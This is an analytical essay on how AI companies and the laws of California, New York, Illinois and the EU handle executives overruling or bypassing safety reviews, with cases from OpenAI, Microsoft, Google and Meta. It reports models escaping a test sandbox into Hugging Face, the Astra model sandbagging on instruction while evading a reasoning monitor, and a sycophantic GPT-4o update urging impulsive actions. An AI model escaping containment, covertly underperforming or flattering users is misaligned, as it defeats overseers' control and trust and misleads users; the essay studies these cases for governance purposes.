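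The document also doesn't name the person who decides that a risk is acceptable. For details of who governs deployment, it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, which leaves the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. In Europe, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee these risks, but the document doesn't expressly give them the power to reverse a release.

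OpenAI's rules are stricter about changing the *Frontier Governance Framework* than about rejecting advice under it. OpenAI must present any material change to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and publish the change with a justification within 30 days. An executive who rewrites a rule to permit a release therefore has to explain the change publicly, but doesn't have to explain a decision to reject the Safety Advisory Group's view of whether a model satisfies the existing rule. The *Preparedness Framework* is easier to change. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides.

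### The rewrite announced in August 2026

That procedure matters because OpenAI is revising the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it "will evolve" the framework. It promised a new version before any model reached the "Critical" level, but does not appear to have published one by early December.

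On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra's cybersecurity capability had reached that level, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was then still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from training to deployment.

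Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't state where the company must specify them or who has to approve them.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, tightened security in its research systems and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI says it restarted a large training run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The company had arguably met the condition by the time it placed Astra at the Critical level if an internal standard and a public announcement are enough to "specify" safeguards, but not if the standard has to be in the framework. The first reading is more practical, since a company facing a new danger shouldn't have to redraft a document before it installs better protections.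 But it also lets the company set the standard while a particular model's progress depends on it.

OpenAI's new procedures change who can stop work during training. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to persuade the chief executive before pausing it.

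The filibuster clause has the opposite default. If the Safety Advisory Group is still unsure about a release, leadership may go ahead without it. Treating the two situations differently makes some sense, because pausing a training run for a few hours costs much less than holding back a finished product, and an AI system that is breaking out of its test environment can do damage within minutes. But a release is often harder to undo than a training run, which is a reason to be more cautious about releases.

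OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes another check that applies by default, a "blocking" alignment evaluation before the company uses a model internally. The overview doesn't state who, if anyone, can waive a failed result. The rewritten framework could specify this, as well as whether leadership must consult the Safety Advisory Group before a release and respond to it in writing. OpenAI's three documents currently compare as follows.

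| | *Preparedness Framework*, December 2023 | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate" |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate | Refers to the 2025 framework |
| Must leadership answer rejected advice in writing? | No, but OpenAI records decisions | No, but OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major deployments | No, but OpenAI documents why it finds the risk acceptable |
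| Who is told | The board, which receives documents without asking and a monthly report | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which has "visibility" and can require reports | The committee and the Irish board, about material changes to the framework |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The board | Refers to the 2025 framework |

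## What the law requires companies to record and disclose

Under American and European rules on advanced AI, a chief executive may release a model against internal advice. In California, a company breaks the law if it releases a model in violation of its own published framework or misleads people about what it did. Neither California's law nor the similar ones in New York and Illinois requires the chief executive to write down why the advice was wrong or tell the board about it. The European Union comes closer to requiring this, because companies that follow its code of practice must justify a model's risks in writing, but they send the justification to a regulator and needn't publish it in full.

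### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and made companies' voluntary promises enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation.

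The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and the governance practices that make sure people follow the framework. The law lets the company choose its own review process and governance practices. A company could give its safety group a veto or let the chief executive ignore the group, and it would meet the requirement either way by describing the arrangement.

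The duty to comply is therefore only as strict as the company's own framework. A company that promises a written answer to every objection risks a penalty if it skips one, a risk it can avoid by leaving out the promise. This gives its lawyers a good reason to keep the framework vague.

A company can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish the changes within 30 days, a deadline that OpenAI's own rules repeat. Suppose executives remove a restriction on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework three weeks later. The company could say that it followed the rules in force on Tuesday. The state could reply that the framework published at the time forbade the release. The state's argument seems stronger because the law requires companies to comply with a framework that they publish, but the law's text doesn't settle the question.

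SB 53 also covers fewer dangers than a safety review might. A risk is catastrophic only if it could cause roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

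The chief executive in the earlier example released a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. If the danger is that human attackers will direct the model, SB 53 may not treat it as a catastrophic risk. The company's framework might cover that danger anyway, but the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so it is unclear whether the company must also comply with parts of the framework that address other risks. The chief executive's excuse, that attackers could already buy a rival's model, wouldn't exempt the release from the law. SB 53 excludes publicly available information only if the public can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that the law covers.

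### What California makes a company disclose

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. It doesn't have to name the person who approved the release.

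It is harder to say whether the disclosure has to mention the safety group's advice. If the framework treats the group's judgement as part of the assessment, the advice is arguably one of its results. But a company could respond that the results include only the test scores and the risk estimate, not a recommendation to wait six weeks.

SB 53 has only a narrow record-keeping rule. A company that redacts a document before publishing it must describe and justify the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A chief executive's private memo isn't part of a published document, so the rule doesn't require the company to keep it. SB 53 also doesn't require the chief executive to put the decision in writing.

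The law is stricter about what companies claim. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it or whether they follow their frameworks. A company probably doesn't break this rule by staying silent about overruling a safety review, but it would by announcing that "our safety experts approved the release" when they had advised against it. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

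Directors may learn through the law's whistleblower protections that a safety review was overruled. These protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally include members of a safety group. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

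A reviewer could use this channel to tell the board about a dangerous release that the chief executive had kept quiet. But the directors might not hear about it for three months, and a reviewer who merely thinks the chief executive made a poor decision may not have grounds to use the channel.

State officials receive even less information about release decisions. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents, but overruling a safety review doesn't count as one, even if the release is dangerous.

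The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For the smallest companies subject to the penalty, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law doesn't specify whether a forbidden release counts as one violation or as a new one each day the model stays on sale.

### New York, Illinois and outside audits

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the duties in California's law. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only their approach, so a one-line account of who approves releases might satisfy California's law but not New York's. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt further reporting requirements. The office might be able to use this power to require companies to report when they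 overrule a safety review, although the Act doesn't mention such decisions.

Illinois passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. The ban on misleading statements and the duty to publish transparency reports have no separate date, so they presumably apply from 2027. It is less clear whether Illinois could penalise a company during 2027 for failing to follow a framework the company had published to comply with California law.

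| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Do whistleblowers' reports go to directors? | At least quarterly | No such rule | At least quarterly |
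| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the audits the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the Illinois law's framework and transparency rules. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

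The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the requirements, explain it and give its rationale. If a chief executive released a model that the framework prohibited, the auditor would therefore have to write down why, even if the chief executive hadn't. That explanation might come a year after the release.

An overrule that the framework permits isn't a deviation, so it might not appear in the part of the auditor's report that covers deviations. It might still come up where the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether the company has given the responsible senior staff enough power. The company has to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

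### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm to, for example, public health and safety. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means.

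Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company sets criteria in advance for how much of each risk it will accept. It then compares the model with those criteria, leaving a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it.

The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the chapter doesn't require the safety group to agree. A chief executive could therefore reject the group's view and conclude that the risks are acceptable, but would break the code by releasing the model after concluding that they were unacceptable.

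The company records its reasons in a Model Report, which must include the kind of justification that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders' views informed the decision.

That description is the closest these rules come to requiring a record of an overrule. A company would struggle to describe the decision honestly without mentioning that its own experts had opposed it. But the code doesn't expressly require companies to report internal disagreement, and a company could describe the steps of its procedure without revealing what anyone had advised.

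The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report. The public may get only a summary.

Under the code, companies also assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, monitoring how the rest of the company manages them, and checking that these arrangements work. The board or another independent body would normally oversee the risks, while executives and their teams manage them. This should make it easier to establish who accepted a risk, but the code doesn't expressly give the overseers a right to reverse a release.

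Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, but a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest evidence of compliance.

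### One release under three sets of facts

Suppose a large developer sells a model in California and Europe. The model can carry out damaging cyberattacks without supervision, so it clearly falls within SB 53. The safety group advises a six-week delay to improve monitoring, and the chief executive refuses.

If the framework gives the chief executive the final decision, the release is lawful under SB 53. The company must publish its transparency report and must not mislead anyone, but it doesn't have to disclose the disagreement. In Europe it must also justify the risk and describe its decision to the AI Office. A Model Report that left out the group's objection might be incomplete, though the company could argue that the code doesn't require including it.

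The same release is unlawful in California if the company's own framework forbids it, for example by banning any release until monitoring reaches a fixed standard. The company has then failed to comply with its framework, and the good-faith exemption doesn't apply because it covers only statements. If the company also announces that it followed the framework, it has probably committed a second violation.

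A violation is much harder to prove under a vaguer rule. If the framework lets the chief executive judge whether safeguards are sufficient, as OpenAI's appears to, the state would have to show that the judgement itself broke the rule. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a court should defer to any honest judgement or ask whether a reasonable person could have reached it. European regulators have more room to intervene, because the AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks whatever their own frameworks permit.

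If the company never ran the required review but told the public that it had, that would be a bypass, and more of SB 53 would apply to it than to either overrule. The company would have broken its framework and made a false statement, and its transparency report would summarise an assessment that didn't take place. The state could probably treat these as separate violations, with penalties of up to $3 million in total, although a court might decide that some of them overlap. In Europe, the company would have no assessment to support its claim that the risks were acceptable, and it could be fined if it gave the Commission false information in response to a formal request.

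SB 53's good-faith exemption is difficult to apply when knowledge is divided inside a company. A press officer might sincerely believe a product manager who knows that nobody ran the tests. The law doesn't specify whose good faith counts, but relying on an unchecked assurance about a dangerous model may not be reasonable.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and other cases

An early public dispute over SB 53 concerned what OpenAI's framework required. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety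 law*).

OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. The company had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked this autonomy.

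The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could prove this, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the framework's wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI says nobody overruled the Safety Advisory Group, because the group agreed that the model lacked the relevant autonomy. The dispute is about who may interpret the framework. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project did, OpenAI's good faith could excuse what it told the public but not the release itself. A clarification published with the model is also weaker evidence of what a rule meant than one published beforehand.

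The Midas Project couldn't sue for a penalty because only the attorney general can do so under SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have announced any finding or penalty over the release by early December.

A more serious incident in July exposed another gap, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report this, because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running and otherwise mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to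 models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the incident and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety claims are deceptive.

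Other lawsuits more closely resemble an overrule. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company released ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that seven private suits filed in California claim OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite such warnings. These are allegations, but they show that a release can comply with SB 53 and still lead to claims under older laws, such as wrongful death laws. In such a case, a chief executive's memo could help the company by showing that it took a warning seriously, or help the plaintiffs by proving that the company knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might advise against writing one, and SB 53 wouldn't require it.

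## Reported cases at AI companies

Outsiders can rarely see an AI company overrule or bypass a safety review. The known cases became public because a former employee testified, someone talked to a reporter, a court released documents or the company admitted a mistake. These sources vary in reliability. A witness under oath can be prosecuted for lying but may misremember a conversation from years earlier. An anonymous employee risks little by exaggerating, though they may know exactly what happened.

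Two of the cases came up in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission. A federal court in Oakland, California, heard the suit in April and May 2026. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and could have gained if the court had restricted OpenAI's business, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued this was the suit's main purpose.

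### GPT-4 in India

The earliest case dates from 2022, before OpenAI published a safety framework. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety group, called the Deployment Safety Board, to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. It was not a board of directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified for Musk in May 2026 that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India before the group had assessed it.

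Microsoft changed its account of the Indian tests. When the New York Times reported the claim in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman said the tests hadn't used any OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that it had run small tests of its Bing search engine with an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. This confirmation makes the case unusually solid, because Microsoft had the most reason to deny it.

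The answer to the first of the four questions is therefore no, and the test was a bypass even though it was small. Because Microsoft ran the test, the case also shows a weakness in reviews that cover more than one company. If a partner has its own copy of a model, a safety group can stop a release only if the partner waits for its approval. The companies hadn't published their rules, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Microsoft had the authority to start the test without that approval. The group had given no advice to answer.

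*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of the events around Altman's brief removal in 2023, states that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test. It also reports that in the winter of 2022 he told them the joint safety group had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the group had approved only one.

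If that account is right, the other two enhancements bypassed review only if OpenAI released them without approval. But telling directors that a review is finished when it isn't can do harm even without a release, because it gives them a reason to stop asking about it.

### The model that supposedly needed no review

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a more direct attempt to avoid the Deployment Safety Board in recorded testimony that the court heard on May 6, 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported a matching story in March 2025 and identified the model as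 GPT-4 Turbo, a faster, cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

Murati said she checked the claim with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and that Kwon's account didn't match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. These details come from a short secondary summary by AI Directory, which is weaker evidence than a transcript, though the Journal had also reported that Murati checked with the lawyer.

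Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said a board can't accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. But he was assuming that Molo would prove the allegations, so his opinion isn't evidence of what happened.

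Murati and Molo agree that Altman made a false statement about the review but disagree about whether the review took place. Murati's version is better evidence because she was describing her own actions under oath, while Molo was saying what he hoped to prove. She now runs a competing AI company, which could give her a reason to damage OpenAI. But she also testified, according to Khaleej Times, that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify removing him. Both versions could be partly true if, for example, some customers received the model before the review was finished, but no one appears to have testified to that.

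Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati and other former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility during cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman said he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest, and that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This general reply doesn't explain where he got the idea that the lawyers had cleared the model. He may have lied or misunderstood a lawyer's remark about a narrower point. Murati's "no" is good evidence that the statement was false, but she couldn't know for certain what Altman believed.

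No court has decided whether Altman told the truth about the review. Musk lost at trial on May 18 because the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. Even a ruling on his claims about OpenAI's charitable mission might not have settled the question.

If Murati is right, the model passes the first question and this was a near miss, but if Molo is right, it was a bypass of the same kind as the product manager's false "minor update" in the earlier example. The second question depends on whether anyone could exempt a model from review, and OpenAI hadn't published a rule on that. The press accounts of the testimony don't include answers to the third and fourth questions.

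By Murati's account, the review took place only because one senior executive checked a claim with the person who had supposedly made it. A less senior employee might not have dared to. A written exemption with the lawyer's name on it would have made the check unnecessary.

### Testing in a week or less

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One said, "We basically failed at the process."

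OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its Preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but this wasn't the best way to do them.

In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had nine days to evaluate GPT-4o's safety and no time to double-check their work. It also reported that an initial analysis after the model's release found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. Under the framework then in force, OpenAI couldn't deploy a model that still scored "high" on persuasion with its safeguards in place. OpenAI's own report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, rated the persuasion risk "medium", which the rules allowed. If the initial analysis was right, OpenAI had unknowingly released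 a model that its own rules prohibited.

Plaintiffs in some private lawsuits over GPT-4o have repeated the claim about a single week of testing. This doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, since they may be relying on the same press report.

The GPT-4o release passes the first question if OpenAI ran every test its framework required, as the company maintains. Nobody has named a required test that it skipped, so the evidence supports calling the review rushed, but not bypassed. Leadership had the authority to decide. On the remaining questions, the reports don't mention any advice against release, so there may have been no objection to answer or to bring to the directors' attention.

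In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with months in the past, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Some had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model that the company was about to release. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

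OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

The company has a point, because the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough a test is. An automated system can run thousands of test questions on a model overnight. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. A faster review might miss abilities like those that testers took two months to find in GPT-4. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomy, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple tools.

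Four days after the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI issued the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and it released o3 the following day. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it now released better models more often and so needed tests that could keep up, supplemented by "periodic deeper dives". Because the new rules were designed for faster testing, a short review of o3 could comply with them fully. This makes the first question less informative, because a review can be complete under the rules and still be much shorter than the one the company would have run two years earlier. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI changed the rules for o3's sake, as a company would normally take months to revise such a document.

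### Google's Bard

In March 2023, Google released Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported the following month that two of the company's reviewers had recommended against the release in a risk assessment because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed Google's AI products, removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

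Gennai disputed this. She told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to recommend whether to go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. In a later statement to Bloomberg, she said she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch with better safeguards and disclaimers was appropriate.

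The first question depends on whose document it was. The head of a safety group may edit a draft, and the edited version becomes the group's advice. If Gennai thought the reviewers were wrong, her edit may have been an ordinary disagreement within the group. If she removed the recommendation so that senior leaders wouldn't have to reject it, she altered a finding and the release was a bypass.

Gennai's explanation doesn't fully remove the problem. Even if the reviewers weren't supposed to make a recommendation, the senior leaders would still have wanted to know that the two people who had studied the product most closely thought it too dangerous to launch. The leaders could have read the objection and decided that an experiment with disclaimers was worth the risk. That would have been an ordinary overrule if the reviewers' judgement counted as the group's advice. Neither newspaper established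 whether the leaders saw the objection.

By Gennai's account, the senior leaders had the authority to decide, so the answer to the second question is yes. Answering the third would require both versions of the assessment, which Google doesn't appear to have published. On the fourth, Google could have withdrawn Bard at any time because it ran Bard on its own servers, but a senior executive who had read only the edited version would have had less reason to withdraw it.

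### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's description of its own GPT-4o update is the clearest account of a company rejecting its testers' concerns. The update, released on April 25, 2025, made the model excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

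In an explanation published on May 2, OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they hadn't specifically identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

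This was probably not an overrule in the strict sense. The testers expressed unease but don't seem to have advised against the release, and OpenAI's framework didn't require a review for flattery. The company had apparently completed its usual checks, so the update passes the first question, but OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for flattery.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't answer the second question, because it uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the person who made the decision. It answers the third more fully, giving both the testers' concern and the reason for going ahead. But OpenAI wrote it a week after the release, when it knew the outcome. A memo from before the release would be better evidence of what the decision-maker thought at the time, and would show whether anyone had considered what might happen if the testers were right. On the fourth question, OpenAI could reverse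 the release quickly, and did so after public complaints.

The reason OpenAI gave was also quite a good one. Testers' vague impressions are often wrong, and a company that delayed every update because somebody felt uneasy would release very little. The mistake was easier to see afterwards. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good.

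### Meta's AI companions

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that a court in New Mexico had made public. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta for failing to protect children on its platforms and had filed the documents as evidence. They concern AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can act as a user's friend or romantic partner.

In the documents, which date from early 2024, Meta's child safety staff objected to companions that could engage in romantic or sexual conversation, including with minors. According to one employee's meeting notes, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted less restrictive rules than the staff had proposed. Another employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls to switch the chatbots off, but that the generative AI managers had refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision. The documents also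 suggest that Zuckerberg accepted part of the advice, since he thought Meta should block explicit conversations with younger teenagers.

Meta said that Torrez had cherry-picked the documents to give an inaccurate picture, which is a fair concern about any evidence selected by one side in a lawsuit. The messages are more reliable than later recollections because employees wrote them at the time, but New Mexico had already sued Meta by then, and some of the writers may have chosen their words with the lawsuit in mind. The messages also record only what other people understood Zuckerberg to want, and Reuters noted that the documents include no messages he wrote. Meta cut off teenagers' access to the companions in January 2026 while it worked on a new version with parental controls.

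If the documents are accurate, Zuckerberg had the authority to decide and rejected much of the advice he received, so the case looks like an overrule. But there may not have been a completed review to overrule. The staff were commenting on a policy as it developed, and the safety framework Meta published a year later covers catastrophic risks from weapons and cyberattacks rather than harm to children. A review under that framework could be complete without considering the companions.

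The advice is in writing, but the decision to refuse parental controls at Meta appears only in other people's notes, and the chief executive's reasons take up a few phrases. A director who wanted to know why Meta had refused would have learned from these messages only that it was, in effect, "Mark's decision". The reported documents don't show whether Meta's directors heard about the refusal.

### Astra, a release that OpenAI slowed down

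On the night of August 6, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was proud it was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, 2026).

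By August 18, OpenAI's precautions were still keeping a significant number of research projects on hold, and the company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On September 1, it said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the model's protections. It also limited who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limit would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to defend themselves.

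OpenAI also chose the stricter rating, "Critical" rather than "High", when the evidence was mixed. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built an attack that worked on the official version, taking 41 hours in total with no expert guidance. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results to justify the lower rating.

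OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its published account is far more detailed than anything available for the other cases, and it includes findings that a cautious reviewer might have cited as grounds for waiting. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test in which researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, whereas the same monitor had caught its predecessor almost every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance if the model attempted it.

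The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had also run short of time. It couldn't finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, and it said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI had itself found new ways around the safeguards that made the model help develop attacks. The company put fixes in place and was still testing them when it released the model.

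These findings don't show that the release was a mistake. Astra was much better than its predecessor at refusing harmful requests. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it never tried to break the rules, while the older model tried 56% of the time. But a reasonable member of the Safety Advisory Group could have advised waiting another month on the same evidence.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the Astra decision

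The public can't tell whether anyone overruled or bypassed OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's announcement on September 1 and its safety overview on the day of release don't mention the group. The system card mentions it once in the section on safeguards, where OpenAI wrote that an internal report had "informed our Safety Advisory Group’s recommendation and OpenAI leadership’s determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

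The sentence most naturally means that the group recommended finding the safeguards sufficient and leadership agreed. But it would also be accurate, though misleading, if the group had recommended more work and leadership had found the safeguards sufficient anyway. There is no evidence that this happened. OpenAI could have ruled it out by writing that the group had recommended the release.

"Leadership" in the card is equally vague, since it could mean the chief executive or a delegate. OpenAI stated Astra's residual risks in unusual detail, including the kinds of connection that its monitoring can't fully cover, but didn't name the person who accepted them.

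The company also didn't update its framework first, although it had promised to in the 2025 version. That version describes safeguards for models at the High level in some detail, but not for those at the Critical level. When leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, outsiders therefore had no published Critical standard to compare them with.

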